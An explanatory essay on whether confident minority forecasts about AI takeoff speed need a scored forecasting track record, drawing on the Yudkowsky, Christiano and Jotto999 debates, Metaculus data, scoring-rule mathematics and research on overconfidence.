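# Whether confident contrarian forecasts need a track record on related predictions

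## What is the dispute about?

Some people hold a minority view of the future with great confidence. Others reply that nobody has earned such confidence without first doing well on smaller predictions that anyone can check. People have long argued this way about stock-pickers and political pundits, and in 2021 and 2022 the argument became unusually sharp among people who write about the future of artificial intelligence. In the central case, roughly, a person is 95% sure that AI will far surpass human ability within days or months of about matching it, while most forecasters who have considered the question give a much lower probability. The person can give reasons at length but has seldom put a prediction on record with a probability attached, so an outsider has very little to grade. The dispute is about whether this sparse record matters, and for what.

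### The vocabulary

Suppose the estate agents in a town expect house prices to rise slowly, and one resident says they will halve within ten years. The resident is making a contrarian forecast, which is one that departs widely from what most of the relevant experts or forecasters say. The group has to be named (here, the town's estate agents) because a view can be unusual among economists but common on a particular internet forum. If the resident also predicts that the next quarterly figure will be lower than the last, that is a narrow forecast, which is about a specific event that anyone can soon check. It becomes a scored forecast if the resident writes "70%" beside it in advance and agrees with a friend on which published figure counts and how to grade the prediction. Ten years of the resident's predictions, kept together with what happened, make up a track record, and the graded ones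 alone make up a scored track record.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated weather presenter gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. A superforecaster is someone researchers have selected for being among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolved within a year or so.

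A builder who studies the plans and says that a new kitchen will take six weeks is taking the inside view, a judgement from one's own model of how the thing works. The householder could instead get a base rate by asking how long the builder's last ten kitchens took, or show deference by accepting the six weeks because a builder said so. Transfer is the degree to which accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another. If transfer is high, someone who is good at predicting how long kitchens take is probably also good at predicting how long cathedrals take.

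Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The same system could keep a firm's accounts one week and translate its contracts the next.

### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the passage from AI of modest influence to AI of overwhelming influence. In a fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff, AI goes suddenly from roughly human level to vastly superhuman. In a slow takeoff, also called soft or gradual, AI has visible and steadily larger economic effects along the way. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, while a fast one requires researchers to have the safety theory ready beforehand, without trial and error.

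Writers disagree about how quickly an AI takeoff must happen to count as sudden. The research group AI Impacts cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, on which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this dispute took place, allows a hard takeoff to last months. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, some critics would use the work people need to do to make the systems safe instead of time, though that work is harder to measure.

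Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which the world spends some time growing too fast for anyone to overlook before growth reaches 100% a year. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found only two candidates, both before 3000 BC.

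Even a slow takeoff would be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson, who expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman systems within another year. Davidson considers "slow" a misnomer for this, and it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

People's probabilities also depend on which definition they use. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who took part in these discussions, gave a hard takeoff a 70% chance in the intuitive sense and about 85% by Christiano's test. A forecast of 95% for "fast takeoff" therefore can't be graded until the forecaster says which definition they mean. Still, the camps really do disagree. Christiano, the leading defender of the gradual view, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, or odds of two to one against.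 Someone at 95% holds odds of nineteen to one in favour. Moving from Christiano's odds to those would require evidence 38 times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not.

### How the argument arose

The argument over takeoff predates the one over track records. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions accumulating over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take anywhere from hours to a few years. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through that essay passage by passage in a live chat, and the two then argued directly.

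Christiano argued that before anyone can build an astonishing machine, someone can build a slightly worse one, which should already change the world a good deal. Yudkowsky agreed that such precursors exist but denied that their effects are proportionate. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions. He expected economic growth to stay near its trend until AI ended the world.

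Track records became an issue because Christiano wanted to bet. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano didn't need to bet against him and could start building a reputation by stating what he found bold and predictable about the next five years. Yudkowsky also said that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson had supported his side more than Hanson's. Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on one bet, about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In December 2021 Yudkowsky said he avoided naming years for AGI because he feared that probabilities put into words would be worse than his intuitions, though he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

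The next round concerned Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can enter probabilities for future events. The site pools these into a community forecast and scores them once the outcome is known. One question on the site is when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must manage four set tasks. Those described in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* include the mathematics part of an American college entrance test and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is much less than AGI in the sense above. Ryan Carey, in a comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), warned that AI had nearly solved the four tasks already and that a system that could do all of them still could not automate all human work.

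In April 2022 the community's date for weak AGI dropped from the 2040s to 2033. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) connected the drop with three releases: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a model and paper suggesting that developers had been training their systems inefficiently. The post also called such a large drop odd, since four or five equally exciting things had happened in the previous decade. On 18 April Yudkowsky remarked that one spends one's life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and he wondered whether it might be saner to forecast what the forecast would be in three years.

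Then, in May, the AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could handle both language and games. The date again moved years earlier. On 12 May Yudkowsky asked why other people needed such inputs to reach conclusions they could have worked out for themselves, and added, "I didn't update off this." He later said the May move was about as large as April's, which he put at five years. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a blog post that recorded the date occasionally, shows a shift of about three years between late April and mid-June, though its readings could have missed a deeper dip in between.

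As it happens, Metaculus users had already tried to forecast a later forecast. Tamay (2020), in *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...*, asked them to name the date for AGI that the site's best forecasters would give two years on. The community's answer was May 2035, and the date turned out to be June 2030. That error lies in the direction Yudkowsky complained of. But it is one question, and the longer run of dates for weak AGI looks much less like a steady slide:

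| When read | Community's date for weak AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
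| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| October 2025 | September 2027 | Tamay's question page |

Not everyone who revised their forecast because of Gato changed their mind about how fast AI was advancing. David Johnston moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026 because Gato removed his main doubt, which was whether anybody would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system. Kokotajlo sided with Yudkowsky here, arguing that Gato only combined components researchers had already published, so the forecasters should have revised their forecasts sooner.

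On 20 May, a Metaculus forecaster who writes as Jotto999 replied in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, never says when, and takes credit at every sell-off. Jotto999 argued that forecasting prestige requires registering enough clear, numerical forecasts in advance, and that Yudkowsky was mocking people who had done this without doing it himself.

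Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defended him in the comments. Bensinger argued that Yudkowsky had said Metaculus users were wrong about one very hard question, not that he could beat them on arbitrary questions. In Bensinger's view, anyone with a model of the subject may say that.

### Three questions under one heading

Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. One is whether a person may hold the belief with such confidence, which depends on the person's reasons, including any that are hard to put into words. Eli Tyre, commenting on Jotto999's post, wished people had better etiquette for distinguishing two kinds of claim. Sometimes a speaker argues publicly from evidence that others can inspect, and means that any sensible person who looked at it would agree. At other times the speaker only reports a private reading of the evidence and doesn't expect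 what they have said to convince the listener. Tyre thought that listeners often mistake the private report for the public argument and find it arrogant. Speakers are sometimes at fault too, when they imply that every sensible person would agree but give no argument. Tyre's example of this was a paraphrase of Yudkowsky's remark of 12 May.

It is a separate question whether other people should move towards the belief because that person holds it, since they may not have access to the reasons. Bensinger wrote that he was not asking anyone to give Yudkowsky credit or to "defer to EY's timelines". He thought disbelief was a perfectly normal response for a listener who lacks the speaker's model and has heard no convincing argument. In June, Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* addressed this question. Garfinkel worried that newcomers might defer to well-known figures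 without knowing how widely opinions in the field vary.

Another question is whether the person may claim to forecast better than others. Such a claim is about performance, and it was Jotto999's main target. The post at first accused Yudkowsky of having "claimed" a great forecasting track record. Kokotajlo objected that none of the quotations contained such a claim, and Jotto999 changed the word to "implied". Bensinger's narrow reading is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own later comment in the thread, which counted his April remark as "a successful advance prediction". Christiano also rejected the narrow reading. He thought Yudkowsky had said many times that he predicts better than other people, and had used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments.

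The three questions can have different answers. A customer who saw the cashier pocket a banknote can be sure of it, while the manager, who saw nothing and has never met the customer, may reasonably wait for the camera footage. Neither has learned whether the customer is a better judge of cashiers than the manager. Kokotajlo answered all three questions about himself in a single comment. He believed that his forecasts about AGI were better than the typical Metaculus forecast. He did not claim a better track record, because he had hardly any, and he thought it reasonable for outsiders unfamiliar with the field to defer to Metaculus rather than to him or Yudkowsky.

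## What counts as a track record, and how many forecasts does it take?

Kokotajlo used the phrase "track record" strictly when he said he had hardly any. Yudkowsky used it loosely when he said that he, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic had each made bold predictions that came true, and told Christiano that he could start producing "a track record like this" too. Almost nobody who writes about AGI has a track record in the strict sense, so it matters a good deal which sense people adopt.

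### The pundit and the four conditions

According to Jotto999, anyone who wants credit as a forecaster must record their forecasts in advance, word them so that people will agree whether the event happened, attach numbers to them, and make enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

The pundit who always warns of a recession shows why each condition matters. Without a record made in advance, the pundit can recall the warning that came a week before a crash and forget the thirty that no crash followed. Without clear wording, the pundit can count either a 5% dip in share prices or a banking collapse as the predicted trouble. "We may be headed for a recession" gives no probability, so it fits every outcome. If the pundit does once write down 80% for a recession by June, and the recession comes, that is only one success, and when enough pundits guess, some will be right by chance.

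Clear wording is the hardest condition for AI forecasts to meet. In the comments on Jotto999's post, one reader remembered Yudkowsky saying at a party in 2005 that an AI beating champions at the board game Go would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. The reader counted this as a success because AI advanced faster from about the time DeepMind's AlphaGo beat them. Jotto999 asked how anyone could grade "a sign of real progress". Even the arrival of AGI could be hard to judge, though some people expect it to be too dramatic to miss. Metaculus's AGI question had ambiguities that could have prevented anyone from settling it, until Matthew Barnett proposed repairs. Christiano thought most AGI forecasts would leave, at best, a few years of uncertainty about when AGI arrived, and he could easily imagine someone arguing in 2022 that it already had.

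Yudkowsky's April 2022 question about the future Metaculus forecast, for which he later claimed credit, also fails on wording. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, or, more likely, everyone would have forgotten it. A commenter called artifex objected that the Metaculus date jumps around so much that most users would have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years. On the site's general AI question, the date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later came back to 2038. Judging a forecaster's insight requires comparing them with other people, because a forecast that nearly everybody would have made earns no credit for insight, even if its author records it properly.

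### Scoring rules

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters can expect their best average score only by reporting what they believe. The obvious rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened, so that 80% on a correct "yes" scores 0.8, is not proper because it rewards exaggeration, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows. If a forecaster correctly believes that a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six, reporting 17% scores 0.72 on average under this rule, while reporting 5% scores 0.80.

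The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. In each, let p be the probability the forecaster states and q the probability they really believe. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The forecaster expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any departure from honesty adds a penalty.

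The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Its expected value is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this average score as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q. The average is therefore again highest when forecasters state the probability they believe. In the die example, stating 17% now averages −0.45, against −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

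The two rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident forecasts that turn out wrong. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by another 2.3 if it doesn't. Giving 0% to something that happens results in a score of minus infinity. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who puts 95% on a fast takeoff loses 0.05 if right and 3.0 if wrong.

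The term q(1 − q) also explains why an outsider can learn little from a score alone. A perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses but about 0.01 on events that are 99% certain. Forecasters can therefore score well by answering only easy questions, and their scores are comparable only when they have answered the same ones. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, makes this complaint about a leaderboard that ranks AI systems against superforecasters, whose forecasts are two years old and were made on different questions. Hatch's firm, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the matter, but the complaint is sound.

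### How many questions separate two forecasters?

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, answer the same questions about events that happen 80% of the time. A always says 80% and B always says 60%. An observer starts with even odds on whose probabilities are right. Each time an event happens, the observer multiplies the odds in favor of A by 4/3, because A gave it a probability of 0.8 and B gave it 0.6. Each time an event doesn't happen, the observer multiplies those odds by 1/2, because A gave that outcome a probability of 0.2 and B gave it 0.4.

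It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply, and the logarithm of each factor is just the difference between A's logarithmic score and B's. On average A gains

0.8 ln(4/3) + 0.2 ln(1/2) ≈ 0.092

per question, in units called nats because they come from natural logarithms. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Dividing 3.0 by 0.092 gives about 33 questions.

That is an average, and luck can easily change the result. After 33 questions, A has only about an even chance of having reached 20 to 1, and B has an 11% chance of being ahead despite being off by 20 percentage points on every question.

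Good forecasters rarely differ by 20 points. If the true probability and A's forecast are both 65% and B's forecast is 60%, the average gain falls to 0.0053 nats and the number of questions needed rises to about 566. A gap one quarter the size takes about seventeen times as many questions because the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. Over 100 such questions, B would score better than A about three times in ten.

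Simulations give similar results. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post by someone who works for Metaculus, describes a thousand simulated tournaments in which a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, competes against rivals whose probabilities contain random errors. The worst rival trailed by 0.08 nats a question, close to the gap between A and B in the first example, and still won about 8% of tournaments of 50 questions. A rival with half as much noise, who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24%. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. One commenter wondered whether a difference that can't be detected with 100 questions matters. Another thought a consistent error of ten points certainly does. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written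 by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, also puts the requirement at around 100 questions. In that project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, participants needed nine months to build a large enough record.

Only questions on which the two people disagree count towards these totals. If A and B both say 70%, the outcome doesn't change the odds. This is a problem for the takeoff dispute, because Yudkowsky thought that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extending current trends.

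The takeoff question can't make up for the shortage. Suppose one person gives a fast takeoff a 95% chance and another gives it one in three. If it happens, the result favors the confident forecaster by just under 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favors the other by 13 to 1. Even if the confident forecaster is right about takeoff, that is much weaker evidence than the 20 to 1 that A gets from 33 routine forecasts.

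### Questions that stand or fall together

All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. A forecaster might record probabilities for 33 benchmark scores by the end of a year, when most of those scores depend on whether two or three companies release their next models in time. The 33 forecasts would then be much weaker evidence of skill than 33 independent ones.

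If every pair of results has the same correlation r, then by a standard formula n results are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones for estimating an average. With a modest correlation of 0.2, 33 questions are worth about four and a half independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because no number of them is worth more than five.

For example, superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the most expensive AI training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, according to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion Yudkowsky started in December 2025. The commenter said this was because they had greatly underestimated AI progress in general. If so, the three forecasts should count as closer to one mistake than three. Likewise, if a forecaster expected rapid progress and got all three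 right, that should count as closer to one success. Metaculus tournaments partly account for this by giving highly correlated questions less weight.

### Points for turning up

A leaderboard rank doesn't save an outsider this arithmetic, because many leaderboards measure activity as well as skill. Until late 2023 Metaculus ranked people mainly by points, which accumulated from question to question. Bensinger called "top Metaculus forecaster" a transparently bad measure for this reason, and another commenter, Alex Lawsen, directed him to a list of points per question. Jotto999 thought that list misleading in the opposite direction, because dividing by the number of questions penalises casual participation. Jotto999 had forecast on 1,114 questions, many of them obscure, but had put little effort into most of those forecasts and never revised them. Jotto999 preferred to compare a person's logarithmic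 score with the community's on the same questions, at the moment the person made each forecast.

Metaculus has since changed its scores but has not fully removed the problem, partly because it wanted to keep a score "that users can reliably increase with time, effort and skill". Its Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance, and the leaderboard adds up these scores. The average on a yes-or-no question is +13, so an ordinary forecaster who answers 1,000 questions collects about 13,000 points, while someone whose average is three times as high but who answers only 100 collects 3,900. The Peer score is more useful to an outsider because it corrects for difficulty by comparing each forecast with everyone else's on the same question, but it still matters whether a leaderboard reports a total or an average.

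Pundits seldom make enough forecasts for any of this to matter. A commenter on *Improvement for pundit prediction comparisons* thought it extremely unlikely that pundits in a prediction contest would answer enough questions to reveal differences in skill, unless some were terrible. The post's author came to agree that getting pundits to make forecasts at all was more important than comparing them precisely.

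### The quarrel over the phrase

Bensinger accepted that scored forecasts are useful but objected to reserving the term "track record" for them. The chemist Linus Pauling made great discoveries and also argued badly for enormous doses of vitamin C. Neither fact is a probability written down in advance, so the strict definition excludes both from Pauling's track record, though anyone deciding whether to trust him would want to know both. Bensinger concluded that if people adopt the strict definition, track records matter much less, because they become a small part of the evidence about a thinker.

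He also accused Jotto999 of applying the definition to praise but not to criticism. Yudkowsky had said that he, Hassabis and Amodei had done well, and Jotto999 replied that this was not a track record. But when Ben Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's errors and called his track record "at best fairly mixed", Jotto999 shared the list approvingly, although few of its items would have met the four conditions.

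Jotto999 replied that Bensinger's reading would forbid anyone to question pundits who can't be formally scored, and nearly all pundits can't be. Garfinkel's list was not a scored track record either, and Jotto999 did not claim it was. But if someone without a scored record repeatedly tells people how well they have anticipated events, others may fairly point to statements of theirs that look wrong. Jotto999 also described the evidence as a spectrum, on which bets are weaker evidence than scored forecasts but still count for something.

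A list of misses is a fair reply to a list of hits because it shows that the hits were selected, but the misses were selected too, so the list can't show how often the person is wrong. Bensinger was therefore right that invoking the strict standard rules out confident verdicts in both directions, and "fairly mixed" is about the strongest verdict such lists can support. The exchange would have been much less heated if both men had said "scored track record" when they meant one.

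They also disagreed about how much scored forecasts are worth. Bensinger imagined having a hundred forecasts of AI benchmarks from every influential person in the field over ten years. He guessed that these would make up 1% to 10% of the evidence about who reasons well about AGI. Small samples alone can't justify so low a figure, since a hundred independent questions with A's advantage over B would on average produce odds of about 9,000 to 1. Correlation between the questions would reduce those odds a great deal, but Bensinger's discount must rest mainly on the belief that skill at forecasting benchmarks transfers poorly to reasoning about AGI. He made an exception for somebody who predicted AI progress extremely well for years. That would change his and Yudkowsky's minds considerably, because they think such progress is very hard to predict.

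Elizabeth van Nostrand, in a private chat that Bensinger posted with her comments and endorsed, proposed five points that she hoped everyone could accept:

1. Narrow, precise forecasting, as on prediction markets, is only one of many forms of prediction.
2. It works for only a small subset of problems, and often the most important ones are not among them.
3. It is much harder to fake than the other forms, and people who make vague predictions and then take credit for whatever happens are getting credit they don't deserve.
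4. A person can have valuable models without being good at narrow predictions. Her example was the writer Nassim Taleb, whose idea of the "black swan", a rare and momentous surprise, is useful, though she found it annoying that the media credit him whenever anything unexpected happens.
5. A model can be true and still too imprecise to be worth much. An investor may know that a share is overpriced, but it is nearly impossible to profit from this without knowing when the price will fall.

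Jotto999 would probably contest the second point. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, had supported it with the good example of someone in 1970 who says that future progress will be in computers and not rockets. The claim is clearly right, yet any single test could fail to capture what it meant. Jotto999 suggested a basket of tests, such as comparing the two industries' shares of the economy, or the number of people who own a computer with the number who have flown in a rocket. The basket makes the 1970 claim specific enough to test, but it doesn't provide a large sample, because its questions would mostly resolve the same way.

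### Should a forecaster name a year?

Jotto999 kept pointing out that Yudkowsky could enter a curve for AGI on Metaculus by dragging a few sliders. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) had declined to name years, partly because he distrusted probabilities put into words and partly because he thought dates for AGI were bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 found the second reason hard to believe because Yudkowsky had spent years telling people they were doomed.

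The distrust of verbal probabilities is more serious, and Yudkowsky had defended it in a 2008 essay, *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He argued that a person trying to catch a ball does better to trust the brain's built-in abilities than to calculate probabilities for where it will land. He thought numbers should come from other numbers, and that making up a figure from a gut feeling only makes the feeling seem authoritative. His example was a conference speaker who put the chance of an error in the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the machine would destroy the world if there was an error also at 1 in 1,000 or more. Yudkowsky did not object to saying that the analysis might be wrong, only to the figures. He granted that turning feelings into probabilities can expose inconsistencies, and that almost any real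 numerical basis is better than a vague feeling.

Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his forecasting research, and that someone who never tests their intuitions can't know whether those intuitions are any good. The ball example supports this answer better than it supports Yudkowsky, because a fielder can trust instinct after thousands of dropped catches have corrected it. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI.

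Yudkowsky now puts more weight on ignorance. He and Nate Soares distinguish easy calls from hard ones in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They consider when dangerous AI will be developed to be the same kind of hard call.

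Jotto999 had already replied to this that uncertainty calls for a wide distribution rather than no forecast. It would be "nuts" to put 50% on a particular twelve months, and nobody was asking for that. Suppose a physicist in 1939 had spread the date of the first test evenly over the fifty years from 1940 to 1989, giving each year 2%, and a bolder colleague had spread it over the 1940s alone, giving each year 10%. The test came in 1945, so the colleague's log score would have been higher by ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. If the test had come in 1955, the colleague would have scored minus infinity, having given that year no probability. The cautious physicist's forecast can be scored in both cases, even if the physicist admits to knowing very little.

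A commenter called adamShimi gave a better defence of declining to submit a probability curve. Someone's beliefs can support a general conclusion without determining a single curve, just as an equation can have many solutions, and anyone who submits a curve anyway is presenting one of those solutions as the answer. That may well describe Yudkowsky's position. But he had conceded a median "well before 2050", which implies a probability of more than 50% by 2050, and anyone can score that forecast without the rest of the curve.

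People who decline to give a forecast also tend to hint at one, and readers who have to infer it from jokes and bets can disagree by ten years. In the December 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky said of a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median for transformative AI was about 2050, that "I don't know" would have been better than "a bunch of wrong stuff". A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* answered that Yudkowsky had not really confined himself to "I don't know". In 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he had written that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter took these to imply a median of about 2028 to 2030, while others read his 2021 remark about 2050 as implying about 2040.

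Publishing dates can also hurt a forecaster's credibility. Yudkowsky thought the forecasters who called their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had sacrificed credibility they would need when 2027 came, though they had presented that year as roughly the most likely, not as a certainty. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and a colleague have given since 2018, so readers can see when each of them changed their mind and by how much. But these forecasts all concern the same event, so even a longer list would be tested against only one arrival date.

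## Why would a confident minority view need a track record?

Scored forecasts about AI accumulate slowly, and AGI will arrive only once, so it may look unreasonable to demand a track record from everyone who has a strong opinion about it. The best argument for the demand doesn't depend on anything peculiar to AI. It has four premises:

1. People's confidence commonly exceeds their accuracy.
2. Most confident departures from informed opinion are wrong.
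3. Nobody can pick out the few that are right by how convincing they seem to the people who hold them.
4. Results can pick them out.

If all four premises are true, an outsider should heavily discount a confident minority view until its holder has results to show. Some of the premises have better support than others.

### Are confident people overconfident?

When people give a range that they are 80% sure contains the right answer, it does so only 30% to 40% of the time. This figure comes from a research summary quoted in *Overconfident Pessimism*, a post about scientists who confidently call a technology decades away. In one study, Soll and Klayman raised the rate to nearly 60%, still well short of 80%, by asking for the low and high ends in separate stages, which made people think of different reasons for each.

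Overconfidence can be corrected, however. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and they are much better calibrated than most experts. A commenter on the post noticed that users of PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions with probabilities, were also generally well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%. Another suspected that overconfidence is easy to produce in a laboratory and fades quickly once people get feedback.

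This objection supports much of the case for requiring a track record, because people who avoid overconfidence have usually been checking their forecasts against results and so have a record to show. Still, the figures on overconfidence are averages, so they can't show how overconfident any one person is. They only give an outsider a reason to treat a stated 95% as probably too high.

### How often are confident dissenters wrong?

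The claim that most confident dissent fails has weaker support. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) states that most mavericks who think they have new evidence against a consensus are mistaken. Lewis compares even people with a reputation for being "correct contrarians" at best to venture capitalists, because their bold guesses are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. If he is right, even a good contrarian should rarely be 95% sure of a bold guess.

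Lewis gives no count for either claim. A proper count would need a list of confident dissents drawn up before the outcomes were clear.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from finance. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. Experts whose contrarian forecasts had come true were the worst forecasters over the long term.

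An interview reprinted in Marotta On Money's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020) adds that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst record overall. It also cites Sung Won Sohn, who credited a successful forecast to visiting a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand at $250 a pair. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the two preceding periods. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* says this pattern occurs because forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls.

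This is good evidence that people who habitually make extreme forecasts are poor forecasters. But it doesn't measure how often dissent fails, and quarterly inflation is very different from a one-time event such as takeoff. The only evidence about confident dissent in general is anecdotal.

There are also anecdotes on the other side, many of them about confident predictions that something would not happen. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew two years later. *Overconfident Pessimism* collects such cases, but a commenter objected that it left out the pessimistic predictions that came true. Its author agreed and withdrew the claim that the scientists were overconfident.

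The author kept a narrower complaint, which is sound. Nobody can consistently claim to know very little about future technology and also be sure that a particular invention is more than fifty years away. Being 95% sure that there will be no fast takeoff is therefore also a strong claim, even if it sounds like ordinary scientific caution.

### Can the holder tell?

If nine out of ten confident dissenters are wrong, a dissenter's confidence in their own argument does little to show that they are the exception. Thomas Kelly (2010) points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that a person who reasons badly may feel exactly as certain as a person who reasons impeccably. Lewis observes that most crackpots can also explain why the experts have missed the point, so having such an explanation doesn't help much either.

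Yudkowsky resists this reasoning in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Dreamers often believe they are awake, but that doesn't mean people who are awake can't know it. If waking people judged only by the belief they share with dreamers, they would have to assign about a one-in-three chance to being asleep. That is absurd, because they have a great deal of other evidence.

The example shows that a person may know something even though people who are wrong would also claim to know it. It is less helpful to a listener, who hears "my argument is sound" both from people whose argument is sound and from people who only think it is. The example also makes the theorist's position look stronger than it is, because waking experience is confirmed every second, while a theory of takeoff may go for decades without a decisive test.

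Forecasting is one way to test whether an argument is as strong as its proponent believes, but there are others. Lewis suggests making the evidence public and seeing whether experts change their minds. He credits Pablo Stafforini with a version that includes a bet, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The contrarian pays the fee if the expert is unmoved, and the sceptic pays if the expert is persuaded. Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff has been public since 2008, with mixed results. Christiano knew it well and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, which is far below 95% but not a dismissal.

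### What results can pick out

Kelly explains how somebody's opinion becomes evidence. If it has rained on 80% of the days for which a forecaster predicted rain, a listener can treat the next such prediction as evidence of rain, just as a chemist treats litmus paper turning red as evidence of acid. The listener needs to know that the forecaster is reliable, as the chemist does with the paper, but neither has to be able to work out the answer independently.

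Denrell and Fang's finding that success was a bad sign in their data looks like an objection. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose interest rates move dramatically in 5% of quarters. A careful forecaster predicts a dramatic move in only 1% of quarters and is right half the time. A reckless forecaster predicts one in 40% of quarters, at random, and is right 5% of the time. In any given quarter, the careful forecaster has a 0.5% chance of correctly predicting a dramatic move, and the reckless one has a 2% chance. An investor who knows only that someone correctly predicted a dramatic move should therefore multiply the odds that this person is reckless by four.

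False alarms distinguish the two forecasters. The reckless one raises a false alarm in 38 of every 100 quarters, and the careful one in 1 of every 200. So a track record can identify good forecasters, but only if it includes failed predictions, and a single correct prediction may be worse than no record at all.

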